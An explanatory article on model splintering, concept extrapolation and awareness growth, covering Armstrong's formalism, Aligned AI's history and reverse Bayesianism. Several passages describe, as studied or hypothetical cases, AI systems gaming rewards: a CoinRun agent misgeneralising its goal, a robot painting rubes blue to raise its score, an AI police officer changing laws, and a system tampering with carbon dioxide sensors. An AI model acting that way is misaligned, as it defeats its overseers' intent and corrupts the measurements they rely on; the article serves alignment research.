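# Model splintering, concept extrapolation and the theory of growing awareness

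## Goals stated in an imperfect model of the world

Model splintering is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described it in 2020. People state a goal in the terms of an imperfect model of the world, and when the model changes, the goal may no longer be well defined in those terms. Armstrong calls the remedy concept extrapolation, which means carrying a goal, or any other concept, over to the new model in a sensible way.

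Armstrong gave an example in a September 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Developers show an AI system pictures of people, with the word "happy" written on every picture of a smiling person and "sad" on every picture of an unsmiling one. The system earns reward for the "happy" pictures. Later it becomes able to change the writing on the pictures it produces, so there are now unsmiling faces marked "happy" and smiling faces marked "sad". The original pictures don't determine which of these should earn reward, because rewarding the smile and rewarding the word give the same result on all the original pictures. A person would guess that the smile was the point, but that guess draws on knowledge from outside the pictures, since developers who wanted a program that reads captions could have used the same training set.

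### Terms from machine learning

A *feature* is a property that a model uses to describe the world, such as the expression on a face, the word on a picture or the pressure of a gas. A *world model* is a set of features together with the probabilities of each combination of their values. The ideal gas law, for instance, relates pressure, volume and temperature. In the picture example, the smile and the word are so strongly correlated in the first world model that the system doesn't have to distinguish them. A *reward function* assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, and training adjusts the system to collect as much reward as possible.

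The boundaries of a feature are less obvious than the example suggests. Armstrong describes a set of pictures that each show two handwritten digits, one above the other. Two zeros are labelled "zero", and two ones are labelled "one". People see two features here, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of a single zero is enough to sort the pictures, and so are hundreds of other fragments. The useful split is between top and bottom if new pictures show a zero above a one, but between left and right if they join the left half of one digit to the right half of another. New pictures are therefore informative even without labels, because they show which features can vary separately. Armstrong told AXRP that he had learned this from working on image classifiers, and that it seemed obvious only afterwards.

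The *training distribution* describes which examples appear in training and how often. The *test distribution* describes the same for the examples the system receives afterwards. Researchers call a difference between the two a distribution shift, and they call the unfamiliar examples out of distribution. An unsmiling face with the word "happy" never appears in Armstrong's training pictures but does appear later. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) uses the closely related terms source data, for labelled examples from the original setting, and target data, for unlabelled examples from the new setting.

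A *spurious correlation* links the feature that developers care about to another feature that merely accompanies it in the training data. A well-known example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow in the background. Ordinarily a few labelled photographs break the pattern, such as one of a husky on grass, and most existing methods give those photographs extra weight. Daniels and colleagues study the harder case of *complete spurious correlation*, in which no labelled example breaks the pattern. Suppose two concepts, $C_1$ and $C_2$, each give every input a label, and their correlation is exactly 1 on the source distribution but less than 1 on the target distribution. A classifier with a perfect training score may then have learned $C_1$, $C_2$ or some blend, and neither the score nor more labelled examples from the same source can be used to determine which.

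In an *agent*, a system that chooses actions, this ambiguity can lead to goal misgeneralization, where the agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something that coincided with its goal only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a simple platform game. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent would miss it and run to the end of the level.

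Much of the early work used small image classifiers, but the difficulty persists in newer kinds of model. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports experiments with Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two models that take both pictures and text. The more kinds of spurious correlation the researchers included in the extra training data, the better both models did on kinds that were not in it. But their accuracy fell on pictures without such a correlation, which may mean that shortcuts had been helping them there. Both models were small even for 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

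### Ontological crises

In the captioned pictures, the smile and the word are both still present after the change, but they no longer agree. A new world model may also lack the old features altogether. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this problem an *ontological crisis*. An ontology here is the set of states and objects that a model contains, and a utility function gives each state a number for how good it is. De Blanc imagined an agent with a model from classical physics and the goal of keeping a region of space at a fixed temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If a quantum model then replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer fundamental or sharply defined, and the new ontology may not include them at all. The agent cannot plan until its old utility function is translated into the new ontology.

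One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model the agent uses. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, works this way. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them that an agent might learn to manipulate.

De Blanc himself proposed translating the utility function $U$ from the old ontology $O_0$ to the new ontology $O_1$. His mapping $\phi$ takes each new state and returns a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state $s$ is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities: $U_1(s)=\sum_{t\in O_0}\phi(t\mid s)\,U(t)$. A search program looks for $\phi$ together with a second mapping in the opposite direction. It adjusts both until each model, with its states translated into the other's terms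 and back, predicts the other's transitions and sensor readings as closely as possible. De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The old model has four places in a row, the agent can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and the goal is to stand at the right end. The corrected model has five places. In the best of ten runs, the mapping matched the two ends with the two ends and assigned the new middle place to the two old middle places with a probability of about one half each. The right end kept a utility of 1 and every other place received 0, which is what intuition suggests. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite list of states, and it takes too much computation when the ontologies are large.

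The corridor is also an easy test, because the same sensor reading marks the goal in both models. Matching structures would help less with the captioned pictures. An unsmiling face with the word "happy" has the caption of the rewarded pictures but the expression of the unrewarded ones. If the mapping split its probability evenly between the two kinds, the agent would get half the reward for the picture, and it would still be unclear what the developers meant. De Blanc sketched another version of the problem in his closing remarks, in which the designers give utilities for only some states of a single model and the agent has to generalise to the rest. Armstrong later took up a similar task.

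Armstrong puts all these cases on one scale, from easy to hard. A car in a new colour is an easy case, because it is obviously still a car. The hardest cases are changes of ontology so large that nobody knows what the old concept should become. Much of physics lies in between. Energy in relativity is a little different from energy in Newton's mechanics, but it clearly continues the same concept. The everyday notion of temperature has at least two successors, a quantity in thermodynamics and the feeling of heat and cold that neuroscientists study. When a concept has several legitimate successors, someone who had built a goal on it would have to choose among them or find a compromise.

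Economists and philosophers study a related change called the growth of awareness. Economists call a person unaware of a possibility when the person does not have it in mind at all, which differs from having thought of it and given it a very low probability.

### History of the idea and of Aligned AI

In a 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, Armstrong presented model splintering as a pattern behind many separate AI safety problems. He argued that researchers should examine the step from one imperfect model to the next and worry less about approximating a perfect one.

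Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman then founded a company, Aligned AI, in Oxford based on the idea. They had met while Gorman was living in San Francisco, according to a profile of her in Fortune (2023). EA Forum's *Aligned AI* lists the company as a benefit corporation, a business with a public purpose written into its charter, that launched in February 2022. Armstrong announced it on 17 February in *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022). The plan was to sell "alignment as a service" for AI systems of limited ability, so that the methods would be in wide use before anyone built a far more general system. Two weeks later, in *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, Armstrong repeated the founders' belief that solving value extrapolation, the part of concept extrapolation that deals with goals and preferences, is "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment".

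Readers of the announcement were divided. Several wished the founders luck or asked about jobs. One had voted the post down because it did not explain what new idea had made an old problem solvable. Another asked how anyone would know that the problem was solved. Armstrong compared the evidence he wanted to what NASA had in 1968, before the moon landing, when it could point to related problems it had already solved and a tested theory of the rest. For value extrapolation, he wanted a similar mixture of success wherever full tests are possible, theoretical arguments for the extreme cases, and failed attempts to break the method. The reader who had asked the question replied that alignment researchers were already aiming for most of this, and doubted that the theoretical part was achievable.

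The experiments that followed were much more modest than the founding claim. By September 2022 the company had released a benchmark, a public test for comparing methods, built from the captioned faces. The task was to notice that face and word no longer matched and to propose several possible meanings for the reward. Armstrong told AXRP that the team began with images because they were the easiest place to start and had some commercial use. He hoped that practice on images would improve the theory, but did not expect the image method itself to align a dangerous superintelligence. Two other groups independently developed similar training methods, called DivDis and D-BAT, at about the same time.

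In 2023 Aligned AI moved from pictures to an agent. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE, to the game with the displaced coin. The paper described ACE as proprietary and only outlined how it works. Jeremy Kahn (2023) covered the result for Fortune and named Gorman as chief executive and Armstrong as chief technology officer. The company had just raised $730,000 from angel investors at a valuation of $24 million, and it had a patent application pending.

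In September 2025, Oliver Daniels and colleagues published the full method, with ACE's training objective and tests on images, text and language models. Daniels and Benjamin Marlin worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and their co-authors included Armstrong and Gorman. Aligned AI paid for part of the research. The company therefore had a commercial stake in both ACE papers, which is a reason to want replications by people without one.

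Aligned AI's activity since then is hard to trace. An undated university profile, EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, lists two further products, EquitAI and ClassifAI. On 11 November 2025, the company's Bluesky account posted about OpenAI's spending commitments (Aligned AI, 2025). Neither founder appears to have published new work on concept extrapolation in 2026. Another company called Aligned AI (2026), which issued a press release from Salt Lake City in July, sells a consumer assistant launched that summer and seems to be unrelated.

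Two questions remain. The first is whether model splintering is the same phenomenon that economists and philosophers study as growing awareness. The captioned pictures give some reason for doubt, since a system that can register both faces and words could have represented a picture of an unsmiling face captioned "happy" before it encountered one. The second is what the experiments showed about whether a learning system can recover the goal people intended when its training data fit several goals equally well, and how much outside help it needs.

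## Model splintering: when old features no longer fix the goal

Armstrong's 2020 post describes models in a way general enough to cover the ideal gas law, Newtonian mechanics and a picture classifier. Each lets a person infer some facts from others, at least as probabilities. For instance, the gas law gives the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and amount, and the classifier identifies the animal in a photograph from the pixels. The formalism includes only what these inferences need, and leaves out how the model does its calculations and whether it describes the world as it really is.

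### Features, environments and probabilities

Armstrong writes a model as $M=\{F,E,Q\}$, where $F$ is the set of features. Each feature is a label with a set of possible values, such as "temperature" with the positive real numbers, or "room empty?" with true and false. A feature can have several values at once (white light has many frequencies) or none (white light has no height). The labels have no meaning of their own, so temperature and frequency, which both take positive numbers, differ only in how the rest of the model relates them to other features.

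An *environment* is a possible situation, described by a combination of feature values, and $E$ is the set of environments the model covers. This set is usually far smaller than the set of all combinations. In Newtonian mechanics, it contains only environments with speeds, energies and gravitational fields at which relativistic and quantum effects hardly matter. These limits are part of the model, so going beyond them counts as a change of model.

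$Q(E_1\mid E_2)$ is the probability that the environment is in the set $E_1$, given that it is in the set $E_2$. For a gas, $E_2$ might contain every environment with a certain volume, temperature and amount of gas, and $E_1$ every environment with a pressure near one atmosphere. $Q$ may be undefined for some pairs of sets. For example, the ideal gas law determines the pressure from the other three quantities together, but not from the volume alone.

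### Moving to a better model

A new model $M^*=\{F^*,E^*,Q^*\}$ is a model refinement of $M$ if it covers at least the same environments and is better by some criterion, such as accuracy or simplicity. Comparing the two requires a way to match new environments with old ones. Armstrong takes a part of the new set, $E^*_0\subseteq E^*$, and a map $q$ from that part onto $E$. Every old environment must have at least one new environment that maps to it, and it may have many. New environments outside $E^*_0$ correspond to nothing in the old model. The new model's predictions about the old environments are then

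$$Q^*_0(E_1\mid E_2)=Q^*\big(q^{-1}(E_1)\mid q^{-1}(E_2)\big),$$

where $q^{-1}(E_1)$ is the set of all new environments that $q$ takes into $E_1$. $M^*$ is a model refinement of $M$ if $Q^*_0$ is at least as good as $Q$.

Armstrong's example is the step from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. The old model has four features: pressure, volume, temperature and amount. The new one adds the volume that a mole of the molecules themselves takes up, which varies from gas to gas. The map $q$ drops this extra feature, so containers of helium and carbon dioxide in otherwise identical conditions map to the same old environment, a container of gas. For one mole in 22.4 litres at 0 °C, the old model is nearly right: the ideal gas law predicts a pressure of one atmosphere, and the van der Waals equation gives about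 1.001 for helium and 0.995 for carbon dioxide. In a one-litre vessel at 27 °C, the ideal gas law predicts 24.6 atmospheres for any gas, while the new equation gives about 25.2 for helium and 22.1 for carbon dioxide. Conditions like these lie outside the old model's $E$ but inside the new one's.

Suppose an engineer wanted to keep the pressure in a tank below 20 atmospheres. Pressure is still a feature of the new model, so the goal carries over unchanged. In Armstrong's formalism, a problem arises only when it is unclear how the goal applies to the new environments. Some readers took splintering to mean simply that one old situation divides into several finer ones, as "a container of gas" does here, but in the formalism this division does no harm by itself.

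Other model refinements change different parts of the triple. Adding electromagnetism to Newtonian mechanics enlarges $F$. Replacing the angle of a light ray by its sine in a law of refraction improves $Q$ without changing $F$ or $E$. Applying Newtonian mechanics to the whole solar system after testing it on Earth enlarges $E$, as does moving a classifier from its training examples to a wider set of test examples. Armstrong's definitions therefore apply even when the features stay the same, which mattered in a dispute over how far model splintering differs from distribution shift.

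### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong illustrated what happens to a reward with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment. A factory handles rubes, which are smooth red cubes that don't glow in the dark, and bleggs, which are furred blue eggs that do. A human supervisor, whose model contains only colour, trains an AI system by giving it one point for every red object. The system can also observe shape, texture and glow, so its model is a refinement of the supervisor's.

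The system now needs a reward function in its own features. Armstrong calls $R^*$ a *refactoring* of the old reward $R$ if

$$R^*(e^*)=R(q(e^*))\quad\text{for every } e^*\in E^*_0.$$

In words, every environment that the old model covered keeps its old reward. In the factory these are the collections of ordinary rubes and bleggs. Counting red objects is a refactoring, and so is counting smooth ones. So is any sum

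$$\alpha\,\text{red}+\beta\,\text{smooth}+\gamma\,\text{cube}+\delta\,\text{dark}\qquad\text{with }\alpha+\beta+\gamma+\delta=1,$$

where each word stands for 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if not. A rube has all four features and scores 1, and a blegg has none and scores 0. One of Armstrong's examples even has a negative weight on red, the only feature the supervisor had in mind.

| Object | red | smooth | cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red |
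|---|---|---|---|
| Rube (red, smooth, dark cube) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg (blue, furred, glowing egg) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The supervisor cannot tell these three rewards apart by their scores on ordinary rubes and bleggs. The difference would be large for a system with a paintbrush, because it could double its score under the mixed reward by painting every rube blue.

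The mixed reward is less harmful as long as the old correlations hold. Suppose the system glimpses an object and sees only that it is red. The weight on red is −1, but $Q$ still links redness to the other features, so the system can infer that the object is almost certainly a smooth, dark cube and expects a reward of 1.

For the same reason, the extra features have not yet caused any splintering. The system's model can describe a blue cube but gives it a probability of zero, and the rewards agree on everything with a positive probability. Armstrong adds a variation in which some rubes are reddish purple and some bleggs are bluish purple. "Red" now has to become "red or reddish purple", but shape, texture and glow still sort every object the same way, so the reward carries over without ambiguity.

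### The definition of splintering

Armstrong then imagines adding one red, furred, dark cube to a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs. One refactoring counts red objects and gives 1,000,000,001, while another counts smooth objects and gives 1,000,000,000.

The existence of two refactorings that disagree is too weak a condition to define splintering. Suppose the new object is an ordinary rube, red and smooth like all the others. One refactoring counts all red objects, and another counts all red objects except this one. They agree on every environment in the old model but disagree about the new rube. Under this definition, the reward would splinter whenever the factory made another normal object, or even if the only change was that the training environment lasted a few seconds longer.

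Armstrong therefore asks for a *natural* refactoring, defined in the technical version as one that "satisfies some naturalness or simplicity properties". For example, if the old reward was the momentum of an object, and momentum still makes sense in the new model, then rewarding momentum should count as natural. A model refinement *splinters* a reward if the reward has no natural refactoring in the new model, or has several that disagree. In the longer version, refactorings only have to match the old rewards approximately, and two natural refactorings that nearly agree do not count as splintering. Armstrong admitted that terms such as "simply" and "approximately" leave much unspecified, and suggested replacing the yes-or-no definition with degrees of naturalness and splintering.

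Features can splinter too. Armstrong tests a feature by imagining a reward that is 1 when the feature has a certain value and 0 otherwise. If that reward splinters, so does the feature. A model splinters if at least one of its features does. For example, total rest mass splinters in the step from Newtonian mechanics to special relativity. In Newton's theory, the mass of a box of gas is the sum of the masses of its parts. In relativity, the molecules' kinetic energy also adds to the box's rest mass, so the mass of the whole and the sum of the masses of the parts are different quantities.

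A feature can splinter without the reward splintering. *Reward splintering for AI design*, a later post on the same formalism, describes an AI system that earns reward when people click "I'm happy with that interaction". The system then begins to track smiles, and in its data people who smile almost always click. The rewarded feature has splintered, because the reward might have been for the click or for the smile. But a policy that increases one also increases the other, so the choice makes no practical difference. The reward splinters once the system encounters people who smile but leave without filling in the survey, and bored people who click at random.

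The same post describes a reward that splinters even though the features it depends on are clear. An AI that works as both a police officer and a social worker is rewarded for enforcing the law and for making people happy. In training, each case involves only one of the two. Then a case comes up in which enforcing the law makes someone unhappy, and the training data don't show how to weigh one goal against the other. Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” models* give a human example, a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Such a person had strong loyalties and little reason to rank them until Yugoslavia broke up.

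### Grue and the meaning of "simple"

The reward that leaves out one rube is a version of a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. As Torsell (2025) explains, Goodman invented the predicate "grue", which applies to green things observed before some future time $t$ and to blue things not observed before $t$. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first observed after $t$. Goodman concluded that what people infer from their observations depends on which similarities they look for.

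Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the starting vocabulary. The definition of grue mentions a date when we start from green and blue. Let "bleen" apply to objects that are blue and observed before $t$, or green and not observed before $t$. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if observed before $t$, otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of green would mention the date.

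Armstrong's definition has the same weakness. He acknowledges that much depends on whether a new feature records the temperature or the distance from a standard temperature. Suppose a heating system trains only in rooms at 20 °C or above, and loses one point for every degree above 20. If its feature is the temperature $T$, the simplest matching reward is $20-T$. If its feature is the distance from the standard temperature, $D=|T-20|$, the simplest matching reward is $-D$. The two rewards agree in every training room. In a room at 10 °C, the first gives +10 and the second gives −10, so a system with the first reward would score higher as the house got colder. Each system might find a single natural refactoring and detect no splintering.

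Even the gas example relies on a judgement of this kind. In the ideal gas law, pressure equals $nRT/V$, where $n$ is the amount of gas, $R$ the gas constant, $T$ the temperature and $V$ the volume. An engineer's limit on pressure could therefore become a limit on $nRT/V$ in the new model and still fit all the old cases. For the one-litre vessel of carbon dioxide, the new model gives a pressure of 22.1 atmospheres, while $nRT/V$ is 24.6 atmospheres. People prefer to limit pressure because it is a single feature and because it is what bursts tanks, but the second reason comes from outside the formalism.

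The simplest reward is also not always the intended one. A reader of Armstrong's post imagined that the factory's manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave those two where they are, but a preference for simple rewards rules out such exceptions. The robot can learn this exception only from someone who knows about the display case.

*Reward splintering for AI design* makes the role of simplicity explicit and turns splintering into a quantity. Each candidate reward function $R_i$ gets a weight $w_i$, which is higher the better the candidate matches the labelled data and the simpler it is to express. The system then compares what it could earn by maximising each candidate separately with what it could earn by maximising their weighted mixture. One way to write the difference is

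$$\sum_i w_i\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_i]\;-\;\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_i w_iR_i\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average result of following it. The difference is zero if a single policy is best for every candidate, and it grows as the candidates pull in different directions.

Suppose the candidate rewards are "count red" and "count smooth", each with a weight of one half. If a machine can make either one rube or one blegg in an hour, a rube scores highest on both and the difference is 0. If the machine can also make two red furred cubes or two blue smooth ones in the same hour, the best score for each candidate separately is 2, but no choice earns more than 1 on the mixture, so the difference is 1. By this measure, a reward can splinter further simply because a system has become more capable, even if the candidates stay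 the same.

A graded measure also handles the grue problem better. The reward that excludes one particular rube gets a low weight because it is complex, so it barely affects the total, and an extra rube no longer triggers a warning. But the weights still depend on the vocabulary, and a system with badly chosen features could wrongly report a small difference with complete confidence.

### Why the comparison must start from training

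If reward B is a refactoring of reward A, and reward C is a refactoring of B, then C is also a refactoring of A. The same may not hold for natural refactorings.

Suppose a system's model covers the training objects and has colour as its only feature. Every red object in training is a cube, every blue object is an egg, and the reward counts red objects. The system first extends the model to the wider world, where colour and shape vary independently, and only then adds shape as a feature. When it extends the model, it can only keep counting red objects, because colour is still its only feature. By the time it adds shape, the model already covers blue cubes, which it has been labelling "blue" and scoring 0. Counting red objects is again the only natural choice, so nothing appears to have splintered.

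If the system goes directly from the training model to the final one, it finds that the training reward could have been for red objects or for cubes. A blue cube scores 0 under the first interpretation and 1 under the second. The two-step route reached an answer only because the system could not yet represent shape at the first step. By the time it could, its provisional extension looked like part of the original instructions.

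Armstrong concludes that an AI system should look for splintering from its model of the training environment, however many times it has refined that model since. This also lets the system discover ambiguities that nobody could have noticed during training. For example, the system might learn much later that rubes contain palladium and bleggs contain vanadium, and that many rubes outside the training set contain vanadium. It can then work out that every training rube contained palladium, so the supervisor's labels might have been about the metal. To do this, the system must keep a record of its training that it can later describe using new features, which would be impossible here if it had stored only the objects' colours.

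### Distribution shift or a change of features

Armstrong presented model splintering as a way to restate the problem of out-of-distribution inputs. One commenter on the 2020 post thought the link was weak, and gave the example of a classifier that is trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs and learns to tell them apart by colour. When it is shown a white cat, the classifier is out of distribution, but its features and probabilities are the same as before. On this view, a change of features is something a system does to itself, unlike leaving the training distribution, which happens to it.

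Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since a remedy for one situation might well work for the other. The commenter replied that the two require different kinds of prevention. Engineers can keep a system within its training distribution by controlling its surroundings or having it detect unfamiliar inputs, but to prevent harmful changes of features, they have to alter how the system learns. The commenter agreed that once either problem had occurred, the options, such as switching the system off, could be much the same. Armstrong was more interested in what the system could do for itself at that point, preferably without anyone switching it off.

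Armstrong has the stronger argument about what the definitions cover. The white cat enlarges $E$ and leaves $F$ unchanged, which his list of model refinements explicitly allows. In a 2022 AXRP interview, Armstrong was asked whether the idea also applied to someone who goes to a new place, with no change in the laws of physics, and he replied that the formalism captures even the smallest changes. But the commenter's example does expose a gap, because an ordinary classifier has no representation of $E$. It will label any picture it receives, and only someone who knows that all the training cats were black can tell that the white cat lies outside the old model. The formalism correctly describes the transition from the point of view of an observer who knows this, but a system that has to notice the transition by itself needs the same knowledge.

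The commenter also observed that in most learning systems, from AIXI to ordinary neural networks, the list of features never changes and learning only updates the probabilities. Mathematically, we can describe any system this way by choosing a large enough $F$ at the outset. Whether an event counts as a change of features therefore depends partly on how we choose to describe the system, and it would be odd for a safety problem to appear or disappear with that choice.

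Armstrong and his colleagues later focused more on distribution shift. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes model splintering as a variation of out-of-distribution behaviour in which the features behind a label stop occurring together. Its main example is death. Doctors once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which reliably went together with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. An AI police officer with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for multiple killings. The people who relied on that definition already had separate concepts of a heartbeat and of consciousness, and medicine changed how the two were correlated in the world.

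This looser definition is easier to apply to machine learning, but it makes model splintering harder to distinguish from older ideas. The most useful requirement it keeps is that a label must no longer apply as it did before. The car in a new colour does not meet this requirement, however far the colour lies outside the training distribution.

Some cases fit neither side of the commenter's distinction, because the system's own actions break the correlation. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, the AI police officer at first treats the law as fixed. Once it is powerful enough to influence legislation, it could satisfy "enforce the law" by having the law changed. Franklin and colleagues describe a system that must reduce carbon dioxide as measured by a network of sensors, and finds it can tamper with the sensors. In both examples the features may be the same as before, and no outside event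 has moved the system out of its training distribution.

The commenter proposed avoiding splintering by defining the reward only over features that every later model will keep, such as the readings of physical sensors. The carbon dioxide sensors are also a problem for this proposal. De Blanc's objection to goals over sensory inputs applies to it, because the readings remain well defined while the system falsifies them.

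Splintering can also affect safety measures other than rewards. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews proposals for AI systems that do their task while changing little else. One proposal is to track billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to penalise the system if they differ from what they would have been without it. Like a reward, this penalty is a function of features. If the system finds ways to change what people care about without changing the tracked features, the low-impact goal has splintered. Armstrong himself warns that "cure-alls cure nothing", because he traces so many problems in AI safety to splintering.

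### Transitions instead of an ideal model

Many theoretical approaches begin with an ideal and treat practical systems as approximations of it. AIXI, for example, considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. Let $M_i$ be the model a real system has at time $i$, and $M^i_\infty$ the ideal model updated on the same evidence. Researchers usually ask how well $M_i$ approximates $M^i_\infty$, and how the ideal model changes from one moment to the next. Armstrong thought they had neglected the direct step from one imperfect model, $M_i$, to the next, $M_{i+1}$.

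One of his reasons is that an ideal reasoner can go through an ontological crisis without detecting it. When AIXI receives evidence for quantum mechanics, it lowers the probability of programs that imitate classical physics and raises the probability of programs that imitate quantum physics. It makes the same kind of adjustment after every observation, so nothing in the calculation indicates that a goal about classical objects now needs attention. Comparing $M_i$ with $M_{i+1}$ would show that some old features no longer have a clear counterpart.

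Another reason is that no ideal is available for values. Some philosophers hope to discover a complete moral system and others to construct one, but nobody has one that a programmer could implement. People do have partial rules and some sense of how to extend them reasonably. Armstrong also argued that a complete system would solve a harder problem than necessary. A sorting robot doesn't need a theory of what makes something a rube if workers remove all the odd-looking objects first. If a few get through, the robot needs a way to deal with only those.

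An ideal can also be too narrow. Someone might define a set of "all possible worlds" that leaves out time travel, or machines more powerful than any ordinary computer, and then turn out to live in a world that has them. Armstrong conceded that one can always fit such a discovery into a Bayesian framework in retrospect, by assuming that the agent had given the new possibility some probability from the start. He considered this misleading, because the agent actually lacked the feature and had to decide what to do when it appeared.

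These arguments support looking at transitions, but Armstrong still faces the main difficulty of the ideal approaches. AIXI's starting probabilities favour short programs, and which programs are short depends on the programming language. Natural refactorings have the same problem because they favour simple rewards, and the choice of features determines which rewards are simple. Armstrong's advantage is that he needs a good vocabulary only for the next step, and people can often supply one.

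### Generalised models

Armstrong later recast the formalism in category theory, which studies objects through the connections between them, and renamed the triples *generalised models*. A relation $r$ replaces the map $q$, and it can link any old environment to any number of new ones, and any new one to any number of old ones. In de Blanc's corridor, the new middle place corresponded equally to two old places. A relation can link it to both, while a map could link it to only one.

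The relation must also respect the probabilities. For any set $A$ of old environments and any set $B$ of new ones,

$$Q_0(A)\le Q_1(r(A))\quad\text{and}\quad Q_1(B)\le Q_0(r^{-1}(B)),$$

where $r(A)$ contains every new environment with a link to something in $A$, and $r^{-1}(B)$ every old environment with a link to something in $B$. Armstrong's intuition is that probability flows along the links. If "a container of gas" has a probability of 0.5 and divides into helium and carbon dioxide, then those two must together have at least 0.5. They can have more if they also have links to other old environments, because probability can flow in from there. If they have no such links, their total must be exactly 0.5. When the relation pairs every old environment with exactly one new one, the two probability distributions have to be identical.

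That last result is awkward, because a change that only makes the probabilities more accurate is then not a permitted connection between models. Armstrong has to treat it as a separate operation, and in his slides he describes most model changes as a division of old environments followed by an improvement of $Q$. He also says there that the theory handles changes of environment well, but does not properly integrate improvements to $Q$ and makes little use of the features. The definition of splintering depends on features more than on anything else, since they determine which refactorings count as simple. The category-theoretic version therefore gives a more flexible account of how two models correspond, but does not determine which of several rewards on the new model is the natural one.

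## Awareness growth in economics and philosophy

In standard Bayesian theory, a person starts with a list of possibilities and a probability for each. When the person learns that some are false, those drop out, and the probabilities of the rest rise in proportion until they add up to 1. Learning in this sense only shortens the list. Economists and philosophers who study growing awareness ask what a reasonable person does when the list turns out to be too short or too coarse.

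### Counting the possibilities

The best-known answer comes from two economists, in the working paper *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010), later published in the *American Economic Review* (Karni and Vierø 2013). They build the list of possibilities from the acts a person could perform and the consequences an act could have, rather than taking the list as given. A *state* assigns one consequence to every act, so anyone who knew the true state would have no uncertainty left.

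Suppose a doctor knows of two pills, A and B, and two consequences, recovery and continued illness. There are $2^2=4$ states: both pills work, only B works, only A works, or neither works. In general, $m$ acts and $n$ consequences give $n^m$ states.

If the doctor hears of a third pill, C, the number of states rises to $2^3=8$, because each old state splits in two. For example, "both A and B work" becomes one state in which C also works and another in which it doesn't. This is a *refinement*, meaning that the new states are more detailed than the old ones but together cover the same possibilities.

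If the doctor instead finds out that a pill can leave the patient addicted, there are two acts and three consequences, which gives $3^2=9$ states. The four old states remain unchanged, and in each of the five new ones at least one pill causes addiction. This is an *expansion*, because the new states lie outside all the old ones. Karni and Vierø call both changes expansions, but philosophers usually reserve the word for cases like the addiction one.

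Their historical example of a new consequence is syphilis, which Europeans did not know of before the voyages to the New World. Their examples of new acts include the nuclear chain reaction that Enrico Fermi achieved in 1942. People already knew about electricity and explosions, but not about this way of producing them.

Karni and Vierø also cover the discovery of a new link between a known act and a known consequence. Suppose the doctor is sure that pill B never cures anyone. The states "both work" and "only B works" are still on the list, but their probability is zero. When a trial shows that B can work, the list stays the same, but four of its states now have a positive probability instead of two. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't produce this change, because conditioning on evidence never raises a probability from zero. French doctors in Panama had missed such a link when they stood the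 legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The bowls became breeding grounds for the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever.

A new link is not growing awareness in the strict sense, because the doctor had the possibility in mind and dismissed it. *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) summarises the economist Burkhard Schipper's way of using a person's choices to tell whether they have ruled out a possibility or are unaware of it. A person who is certain that it won't rain doesn't care what an act would bring in the rain, but does care what it would bring in dry weather. Someone who is unaware of rain makes choices that depend on neither "rain" nor "no rain".

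### Reverse Bayesianism

Karni and Vierø's rule for all these cases is *reverse Bayesianism*: growing awareness leaves the ratios between the probabilities of old events unchanged. If $\pi$ is the old probability and $\pi^*$ the new one, then for any two old states $s$ and $s'$ with positive probability,

$$\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(s')}=\frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(s')}.$$

Suppose the doctor gives the four original states probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then learns about addiction and gives the five new states 0.2 in total. That leaves 0.8 for the old states, so each keeps 80% of its former probability.

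| Pill A | Pill B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| recovery | recovery | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| illness | recovery | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| recovery | illness | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| illness | illness | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| addiction | recovery | – | 0.04 |
| addiction | illness | – | 0.04 |
| recovery | addiction | – | 0.04 |
| illness | addiction | – | 0.04 |
| addiction | addiction | – | 0.04 |

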